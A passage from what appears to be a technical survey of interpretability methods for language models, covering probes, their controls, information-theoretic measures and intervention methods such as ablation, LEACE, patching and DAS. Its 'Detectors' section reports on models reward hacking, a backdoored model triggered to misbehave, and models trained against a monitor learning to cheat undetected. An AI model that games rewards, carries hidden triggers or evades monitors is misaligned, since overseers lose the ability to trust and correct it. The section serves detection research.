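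The test is also partly circular. Separation depends on the distance between the two centroids, and the intervention removes the direction that connects them, so the centroids coincide by definition at the layer where it is applied. The only open question, as Henry notes, is how much of the difference later layers restore.

In a small follow-up test of next-token predictions, removing the concept's direction had a specific effect in 27 of 28 models. But the effect was not detectably stronger at the peak of the separation curve than at a matched control. The directions therefore affect the models' predictions in some way, but the peaks have no demonstrated special role.

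### Separable early, aligned with the output late

Class separation can be useless if it lies along a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, which focuses on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. They tested seven Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, usually with eight examples, and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model writes a label.

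A language model scores every word $w$ in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final activation $h$ with an output vector $E_w$. It prefers "positive" to "negative" if

$$(E_{\text{positive}}-E_{\text{negative}})\cdot h>0$$

The choice between these two words depends only on the position of $h$ along the difference between their output vectors. If activations for positive and negative reviews are far apart but differ only at right angles to that difference, a probe can separate them perfectly, but the separation doesn't affect which of the two words the model chooses. Yang and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best linear boundary through the origin. It reaches that limit if the best direction coincides with the difference between the two output vectors and no other word scores higher than both labels.

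One study measured decodability and alignment at every layer. Decodability, which the study calls separability, is a linear probe's accuracy on new inputs. Alignment is how well the main directions of variation, and the gap between the classes, match the difference between the labels' output vectors. In Llama2-70B, decodability rose in the early layers and levelled off before alignment rose sharply. On film reviews, the main direction of variation corresponded to irrelevant words at layer 20, but at layer 21 its second most likely word was "negative".

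Without examples in the prompt, decodability was almost as high, but the model's accuracy was about 80 points lower. Going from 4 to 24 examples also improved alignment but hardly changed decodability. The examples therefore seem mainly to help the model put a distinction it already makes into the requested words, and seem to add little to its ability to tell the classes apart.

The 80-point gap does not measure a difference in understanding, because an answer counted as correct only if the label was the model's first choice among all the words in its vocabulary. Without examples, the prompt may not show which words the researchers expect, so accuracy can be close to zero even if the model correctly identifies the sentiment of every review.

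Yang and colleagues then switched off two kinds of attention head, a tenth of all heads at a time. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads find earlier places in the prompt that resemble the current one and copy what came next, here the labels of the examples.

| Heads switched off | Model's accuracy | Main effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
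| Random heads | 79.13% | Almost none |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Decodability falls |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Alignment falls, decodability stays largely intact |

With the induction heads turned off, a probe can still recover most of the labels from the activations of a model whose answers are almost always wrong. None of these datasets has more than six labels, so guessing among them would be right at least about 17% of the time. The model must therefore mostly have been writing words that were not labels. This is strong evidence that a model can separate classes well and still answer incorrectly, so wrong answers alone don't show that a model lacks the concept.

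*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer measurements in Llama-3-8B on three datasets. Decodability again peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the last layers. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no numerical values. The replication adds only a little breadth, because the original study had already used the same model and two of the datasets.

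In another, more informative experiment, Choraria and colleagues calculated the average change that the examples in a prompt make to the activations for film reviews. They added this vector to each review's activation without examples, then scored the words in the usual way. Accuracy was about 86%, compared with about 95% for the model with real examples. The added vector was the same for every review, so everything that distinguished positive from negative reviews must have been in the activations without examples. The 86% is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from many combinations of layers and strengths, but it supports the view that the model had the distinction all along.

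### Separation that comes and goes

These studies record activations at one point, just before the answer or at the end of a text. A model that reasons in writing passes through many such points, and Chun and colleagues found that separation changes from one to the next. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning needed the written steps to do well on their logic task. It gave the right final answer for 99.2% of expressions when it wrote out its steps and for 59% when it had to answer at once, where guessing would give 50%.

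Manifold capacity rose before a step's result, first in layers 13 to 15 and then across the network. After the result, it fell first in the middle layers and later in the early layers. Even after capacity had fallen, a probe could still decode the step's result with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps. A researcher who measured capacity only at the end of the solution, or only in a middle layer shortly after the step, could easily conclude that the model had never separated "true" from "false" for that step.

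Capacity rises again when a later step needs the result, but this could simply be because the model usually writes the earlier result again at that point. Chun and colleagues therefore told the model to write asterisks in place of the logical values. Capacity for the earlier results still rose, so preparing to write those words cannot fully explain the increase.

The pattern also appeared in a task closer to ordinary language. The model read a paragraph about an applicant, picked out facts such as age and income, compared them with thresholds and combined the results into a decision. Both tasks have fixed steps, and the models were small or medium-sized, so it is unclear whether separation appears and disappears in the same way when a large model works on an open-ended problem.

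### Similarity between layers

A separation curve shows how far apart two classes are at each layer, but not whether they differ in the same direction across layers. Researchers can check this by comparing the direction between the class centroids at one layer with that at another. Henry did this for 34 cases in which a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak in separation. The average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. This is well above the roughly 0.02 expected for random directions, but far below 1, the value for identical directions.

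Such a low cosine could arise because later layers add to the concept's earlier representation in the residual stream, which is a simpler explanation than the model replacing that representation with another. Suppose the class centroids at layer 4 differ by a vector of length 1, and later layers add a difference of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old difference and the new total is then $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, even though the original difference is still there in full. Researchers can distinguish replacement from addition by measuring how far apart the classes at the later layer still are along the earlier direction. Henry leaves open whether the two peaks reflect separate representations or one that rotates gradually.

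In either case, a probe trained at one layer, or at one moment within a layer, may fail at another where the classes are just as well separated. Chun and colleagues found that the direction that separates "true" from "false" when the model computes a result differs from the one that separates them when it uses the result later.

Measures such as CKA are less suited to this question because they compare whole layers. They respond to everything that varies between the inputs, and a single concept may account for very little of that variation. CKA between two layers can therefore be high even if the representation of one concept changes, or low even if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues made a more specific comparison by checking which of a layer's main directions of variation remain in the next layer and which words those directions correspond to. Once alignment began to rise, most layers kept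 the directions related to the labels and weakened the others. The last few layers did the reverse, and the match between activations and labels became slightly worse, which is another reason not to rely on the final layer alone.

### From curves to causal tests

Observation can show at which layers, tokens and moments a distinction is visible, and how that changes with the prompt. It has had mixed success in predicting the effects of interventions. Henry drew the wrong conclusion from the curves about the best place to intervene. Yang and colleagues had more success. They predicted that if examples in the prompt mainly improve alignment, adding the output of induction heads to a run without examples should improve the answers. When they did this at layer 30 of Llama2-70B, accuracy rose substantially.

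The difference may be that the second hypothesis covered how the activations affect the output, as well as where the classes lie far apart. The findings of Chun and colleagues suggest a similar hypothesis, that a model can use an earlier result only while its capacity is high. If so, erasing the result then should change the next answer more than erasing it when capacity is low but a probe can still read it. If both erasures have the same effect, the rise and fall in capacity is probably a side effect of the computation.

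An intervention would be premature for the hateful tweets. A more useful first step would be to ask gpt-oss-20b to classify tweets whose labels most people accept, and to train a probe on new activations at every layer, including at the position where the model gives its answer. If the model classifies the tweets well and the distance ratio is still close to 1, the ratio was the wrong measure.

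## Probing experiments and their controls

A probe might settle whether gpt-oss-20b's activations distinguish hateful tweets from other tweets, which a distance ratio cannot do. To train a probe, a researcher saves the frozen network's activations for labelled tweets, then fits the probe's weights to predict the labels from those activations.

### Training and testing a probe

Each layer gets its own probe, because a direction that separates two classes at layer 10 may not separate them at layer 20. The most common choice is logistic regression, which converts an activation $h$ into a probability that the tweet is hateful:

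$$p(\text{hateful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimize

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of tweet $i$. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, and the second penalizes large weights. This penalty, called regularization, matters because 200 tweets in 2,880 dimensions are separable under any labelling. Countless boundaries fit the training tweets perfectly, and some of them depend on directions that the network itself ignores. The penalty favours boundaries that leave a wide gap on both sides.

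A simpler probe, the difference of means, uses the line from one class centroid to the other as its direction and usually sets its threshold halfway between them. It requires no search for weights, so it works with few examples. It gives the best possible boundary for two round clouds, but on long, thin clouds like the two pencils, it can make mistakes that logistic regression avoids.

The test inputs should come from different sources than the training inputs. If reviews of the same film appear in both sets, a probe can learn to label reviews as negative when they mention a certain unpopular film, then score well on the test without detecting sentiment. All reviews of a film should therefore go into the same set, as should all tweets from one account and both halves of a matched pair. Researchers also need a third set for choosing the layer and the strength of the penalty, so that these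 choices don't inflate the test score.

The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish a probe's accuracy from chance. With 40 test tweets, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be weak evidence that a probe does better than guessing. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak.

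A probe's accuracy on new inputs can reveal a difference that a separation score misses, as with the two clouds in 1,000 dimensions. But the probe may respond to something that only correlates with the concept, or may itself have learned the task from the labels. Researchers have developed controls for both problems.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second probe on meaningless labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always be an adjective and "the" always a verb. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity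 is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A probe can have 97% accuracy and almost no selectivity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, of which 960 also occur in the training text. The probe uses the activations only to identify each word, not to extract any grammatical information, and assigns the tag that word most often had in training. This is right for 950 of the familiar words and wrong for the ten that have an unusual role in this text. The probe labels all 40 unfamiliar words "noun", which is right for 20 of them, so it gets 970 words right, or 97%. On the control task, the same method is right for all 960 familiar words, because each word's random tag never varies, and for perhaps five of the others by chance. Control accuracy is therefore 96.5%, and selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is half a percentage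 point.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. Their nonlinear probe has one hidden layer between the activation and the predicted tag.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
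| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons can also memorize almost any assignment of tags to words. It may not have memorized the real tags, but it could have reached 97.3% accuracy even if the activations contained little more than word identity, so its score is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

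Shrinking the probe raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also raised it at some settings. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help, and it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4 for a probe with two hidden layers.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this helps the probe there. By accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because a probe on an untrained network reached 96.3%. The selectivity of that probe, however, was only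 20.6.

Control tasks need some surface property that recurs across inputs, as words do. Whole film reviews rarely recur, so memorizing a random label for each review wouldn't help a probe on new ones. A researcher could instead give each film or each author a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar with positions in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from that reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they must detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.284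 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity. Its method gets the label by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random word tags, about 20 points below its score on the real tags. Selectivity would rank this method last among the probes compared, although other tests ranked it first. Using control tasks this way assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but that success also depends on how easily the probe can read word identity from the activations. A low selectivity can therefore come from either the probe or the layer.

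### Counting the bits

Selectivity compares two final scores but doesn't measure the effort needed to reach them. Voita and Titov (2020) measure that effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The message is short when the probe is confident and correct, but Alice and Bob must first obtain the probe.

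In the online code, they train it as they go. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the last label, number $t_S$:

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j)$$

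Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Suppose 1,000 film reviews have two equally common sentiment labels, and probes on two layers both end up assigning the correct label a probability of 0.95. At one layer, the probe stays at chance until it has been trained on 100 reviews. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 0.074 bits each, for a total of 167 bits. At the other layer, the probe stays at chance until it has been trained on 500 reviews, and the total is 537 bits. Sentiment is therefore much easier to learn from the first layer, even though the final probes are equally good.

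A second method, the variational code, sends the probe itself and includes the cost of its weights:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$ and gives the code length Alice needs to send Bob the probe's weights.

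Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word a fixed vector, while the vectors from layers 1 and 2 depend on context. The code lengths here are for the variational code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
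| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. This makes sense, because a word's random tag depends only on the word, while its real tag can depend on context that layer 0 doesn't have. But the random tags take 64% more bits to send, because the probe has to memorize them one word at a time. At layer 1, the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Without any probe, sending either set of tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.

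The online code gave similar results, and code lengths were more stable than accuracies. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

A short description length is good evidence against memorization, but the probe may still have learned a simple shortcut instead of the right property. If nearly all negative reviews in a collection contain "dreadful", a probe needs very few examples to learn to detect that word, so the description length is short even if the probe has not learned to detect sentiment.

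### Usable information and word baselines

No layer adds information about a concept in the usual sense, but it can make the information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. They start by fixing a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let $C$ be the concept label and $H$ the activation. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average cost that any predictor in the family can achieve:

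$$H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid H)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[H](C)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in cost from seeing the activation instead of nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to C)=H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid H)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If the family is restricted, a layer can create usable information. For the square whose diagonally opposite corners share a class, logistic regression gets 0 bits of usable information from the two coordinates, because it does best on average by giving both classes a probability of one half at every corner. With the extra ReLU neuron, it gets the full 1 bit.

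Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond some other variable. With the input words $W$ as that variable, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to C\mid W)=H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid W)-H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid W,H)$$

A common question about probes is how much the activations contribute that a classifier could not get from the words alone. Researchers can estimate this by comparing a probe trained on simple word features with one trained on both those features and the activations.

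BERT's activations sometimes provide little or no more information about a linguistic property than word vectors that ignore context. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared the two in 11 languages. For part of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of them. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher for BERT in all the languages they analysed, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part of speech is a poor probing task because most words are barely ambiguous.

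Subject–verb agreement seems to be a better test because the subject can be several words away from the verb, though the last word before the verb is often enough to predict the verb's number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the noun nearest the verb is singular but the verb is plural. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict from the text before the verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe on Pythia-410M reached 93% accuracy. Always choosing the more common answer gives 66.9%, and a baseline that uses only the last word before the verb gives 84.7%, so a single word is enough for about two thirds of the probe's gain over always choosing the more common answer. One likely reason is that every sentence in the collection has at least one noun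 between the subject and verb whose number is the opposite of the subject's. When the last word before the verb is such a noun, predicting the opposite of its number gives the right answer.

### Testing on differently built datasets

A classifier that exploits a quirk like this would fail on sentences without the intervening noun. Testing a probe on a dataset built differently can therefore expose a shortcut that works on both the training set and an ordinary test set. For sentiment, a researcher could train on long film reviews and test on product reviews, then on sentences such as "There is not a dull or wasted minute in it", whose individual words suggest the opposite sentiment. The second test is more informative, because product reviews and film reviews share many positive and negative words.

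A probe's success on a new dataset rules out only the cues that the two datasets don't share. Failure is also ambiguous. If the new texts are shorter, for example, they may shift all activations in the same direction and push nearly every score to one side of the old threshold. Accuracy can then fall to 50% even though the probe still ranks almost every positive text above every negative one. A ranking score, or a new threshold set on a few examples, shows whether this has happened. If the ranking fails too, a new probe trained on the new dataset can show whether the concept is absent there or lies along a different direction.

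### Simple or expressive probes

Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual preference for simple probes. If the purpose of a probe is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a concept, then every probe gives a lower limit:

$$I(C;H)\ \ge\ H(C)-H_q(C\mid H)$$

Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the activation, and $H_q(C\mid H)$ is the average negative log-probability that the probe $q$ assigns to the correct label. A better probe gives a higher, and therefore tighter, lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

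The argument is valid, but it makes probing almost pointless, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations contain as much information about any concept as the sentences do. A powerful enough probe with enough data would find parts of speech, sarcasm and the author's nationality as far as they can be inferred from the text, and would do equally well at layer 1 and layer 20. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call for a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted, and description length and usable information are two such definitions.

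Some researchers prefer simple probes because they want to know what the network has computed, and a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. This may have happened in an experiment by Hewitt and Liang. Their nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while their linear probe usually labelled it correctly as a singular one. They suspect that the nonlinear probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them into a category that the activations did not indicate. Barez and colleagues add that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to an algorithm that the network does not carry out.

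A simple probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probes were better than simpler ones at finding which word each word depends on grammatically, even when the settings were chosen for selectivity. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the board from its activations only with nonlinear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty. Neel Nanda later showed that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn. This is the same pattern as the square with matching opposite corners, so the board was not linearly accessible under the original labels.

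The choice of probe should therefore depend on the claim. A linear probe with a control is better evidence that a network has learned a concept and made it easy to read from its activations. To show that a concept is absent, for example that a speech model has discarded the speaker's identity, researchers should use the most powerful probe available, because a linear probe can fail for too many other reasons.

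### Predicting activations from concepts

Probe accuracies for different concepts are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) decoded the speaker from the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This gap doesn't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than sounds. Accuracy can also mislead when two concepts occur together, since a probe for one can succeed by detecting the other.

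Shen and colleagues address both problems with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activation from labelled features of the input, such as the speaker, speech sound, word and grammatical role. They fit the probe with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and record the share of the activations' variance that it fails to explain, $1-R^2$. They then remove one group of features, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained share grows. The increase is what that group contributes beyond all the others. If grammatical role were decodable only because it correlates with word identity, removing it would leave the unexplained share unchanged.

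In BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, grammatical features contributed something that word features could not replace, although word features contributed more. In the basic wav2vec2 model, speech sounds and acoustic features each contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though probes decoded the speaker more accurately. This contrast between contribution and decoding accuracy was greatest in a version of wav2vec2 trained further to identify speakers. In its last layers, speech sounds explained almost none of the variance once the probe had the speaker's identity, yet an ordinary probe could still decode them well above chance.

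An encoding probe measures how much of the variance in activations a concept explains, not how important the concept is. For the two clouds in 1,000 dimensions, a probe given only the class label would explain 0.9% of the variance, even though the label can be decoded with 99.9% accuracy. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, the description's contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature between models more than rankings of different features.

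### Probe scores and the loss during training

A probe score for a finished model doesn't show when or why the concept became decodable. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including part of speech, types of names and word frequency, across 19 saved stages of training for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained a probe for each concept at each stage and layer, and used the probe's weights to define the concept's subspace, the set of directions along which the probe reads the concept. They then calculated the gradient of the next-token loss, the direction in activation space along which a small change would raise the loss fastest.

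Their measure starts from the share $\pi$ of the gradients' total squared length that falls inside the concept's subspace. For a random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the expected share is $k/d$, so they take

$$\mathrm{OE}=\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

In Pythia-410M, the part-of-speech subspace has 15 of the 1,024 directions, so a random subspace of the same size would capture about 1.5% of the squared length. If the part-of-speech subspace captured 6%, the value would be about 2. Concept Energy is this value for the real probe minus the value for a probe trained on a control task. The subtraction removes the part that comes from word identity. A positive Concept Energy means the model's prediction error is especially sensitive to changes in the directions that encode the concept.

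Probe scores mostly rose during training and then stayed high, but Concept Energy for most of the grammatical and semantic concepts peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, then declined while staying above zero. For word frequency in one layer of Pythia-1B, Concept Energy peaked early, fell and rose again. About 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

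This order depends heavily on which point is used. Using the highest peak instead of the first, Concept Energy comes earlier for eight concepts in one model and seven in the other. Using the point where half of its total has accumulated, it comes earlier for only four concepts in each model. The safer finding is that the two curves have different shapes. A probe score can stay flat while the loss becomes more or less sensitive to the same directions.

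A property can also remain decodable as the models' outputs come to reflect it less. Pythia-410M's predictions most resembled plain word frequencies at step 256, and Pythia-1B's at step 128. The resemblance then weakened as the models learned to use context, but probes could still decode word frequency about as well as before. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an activation, while removing a concept's information is a much larger change.

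### Detectors

Some probes are used only as detectors. They have to flag the right cases but don't have to explain anything, so a correlation is enough if it holds for the inputs they will be run on.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to detect reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing what the task was for, for instance by copying a memorized solution. Goodfire tested three leading open models and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It built the probes from the difference in mean activations between simple artificial code examples, then used them on real runs. The probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cases that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning.

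Goodfire also looked for the internet texts that produced the strongest response along this direction. They included passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information. This is good evidence that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, even in very different texts. The word "know" in the title suggests more than this evidence shows, since a model could register that a situation resembles cheating without this affecting what it does next.

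Barez and colleagues describe an earlier detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model trained to behave badly whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. The detector's direction was the difference between activations for pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". None of the pairs contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the direction picked out triggered prompts with a ranking score above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that triggered and ordinary prompts lie so far apart that many directions separate them. This separation made the detector easy to build, so its success is only weak evidence about what the direction means, including whether the model was aware of being dangerous.

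A probe used as a detector must also keep false alarms rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its probe's threshold so that 5% of honest cases in the validation data trigger an alarm. Suppose such a probe catches 90% of the cheating in 10,000 runs. If half the runs involve cheating, about 95% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% do, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The paper also trains models against the probe's outputs, which is a harder test because training may teach a model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

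A probe may detect reward hacking by relying on a by-product, such as a trace of the task's wording that has no effect on whether the model cheats. Such a probe would be just as useful for raising alarms, but it would not show why the model cheats. To claim that the model cheats because of what the probe detects, researchers have to change that part of the activation and see whether the cheating changes.

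## Intervention experiments and how they can mislead

A network with two hidden units can show what an intervention adds to a probe. Each input has a label $y$, either 1 or −1. Both units copy the label, so the activation is $(y, y)$, and the output equals the second unit. A probe on either unit always predicts the label correctly. For an input with label −1, replacing the first unit's value with its value from an input with label 1 changes the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), but the output stays at −1. The same replacement in the second unit changes the output to 1. The interventions show that the output depends only on the second unit, even though the classes are equally far apart along both.

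A researcher would normally estimate the direction here as the difference between the class centroids, (2, 2), which points equally along both units. Changing an activation along this direction flips the output, even though half of the change goes into a unit that has no effect. An intervention can therefore succeed even when its direction only partly matches what the network uses.

### Removing information

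Ablation removes something from an activation. Researchers can set a whole component to zero, or to its average over many inputs. To remove a single direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Subtracting $(v\cdot h)\,v$ from each activation $h$ sets its value along $v$ to 0, which may be unusual. If all film reviews have values between 5 and 9 along $v$, 0 is abnormal for both positive and negative reviews. Subtracting $(v\cdot(h-\mu))\,v$ instead, where $\mu$ is the average activation, gives every review the average value along $v$.

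*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses probes to choose what to remove. In its procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), researchers train a linear probe with weights $w$, remove that direction from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. They then run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how its performance changes. The paper treats the test as relevant only when a probe can predict the property, reasoning that the model could not otherwise use the information. This holds only if the probe can extract all the information the network can. A linear probe fails on the square whose opposite corners share a class, although one ReLU neuron is enough to make the label readable.

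Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP also makes random changes to activations. A likely reason is that a probe with few examples per dimension can always fit its training data, so later rounds remove directions unrelated to the concept. They found two alternatives more targeted. Mean projection removes only the direction $\delta=\mu_A-\mu_B$ between the centroids. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also moves activations along $\delta$, but by a different amount. For two classes, it computes

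$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. Both methods make the centroids coincide, after which logistic regression can do no better than give every input the same probability. Mean projection deletes all variation along $\delta$, including variation unrelated to the label. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit that brings the centroids together. Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

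### Adding and swapping information

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The vector is often the difference between two centroids, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes as intended, later layers respond to this vector. But real inputs may never change the activations in this way, and $\alpha$ can be set outside the range that they produce.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with values the model produced on another real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it with two prompts in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" but replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component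 matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A component carries much more than one concept, so researchers often swap only the value along one direction:

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The base is the run that researchers change, and the source is the run that supplies the new value. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment swap used a base and a source in this way.

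Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the direction from the results of interventions. Researchers first write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, such as "find out whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the matching verb". For each pair of sentences, the algorithm determines the answer $c$ that the model should give if the subject's number came from the source and everything else from the base. DAS then learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space and swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates:

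$$h'=R^\top\left[(I-\Pi)R\,h_{\text{base}}+\Pi R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only $R$, to minimize

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\left(c_i\mid x_i,h'_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the base input. With $k=1$, this is the single-direction swap above, with a learned $v$. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only the $k$ directions instead of the whole rotation. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

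| Method | Change to the activation | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation or erasure | Removes a component, a direction or a concept's linear trace | The model relies on the missing part |
| Steering | Adds a chosen vector | Later layers respond to the vector |
| Activation patching | Copies a component's activation from another input | The component carries enough to change the answer |
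| Single-direction swap | Copies only the value along one direction | The direction carries enough to change the answer |
| DAS | Copies the value along learned directions | Some directions exist that have this effect |

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

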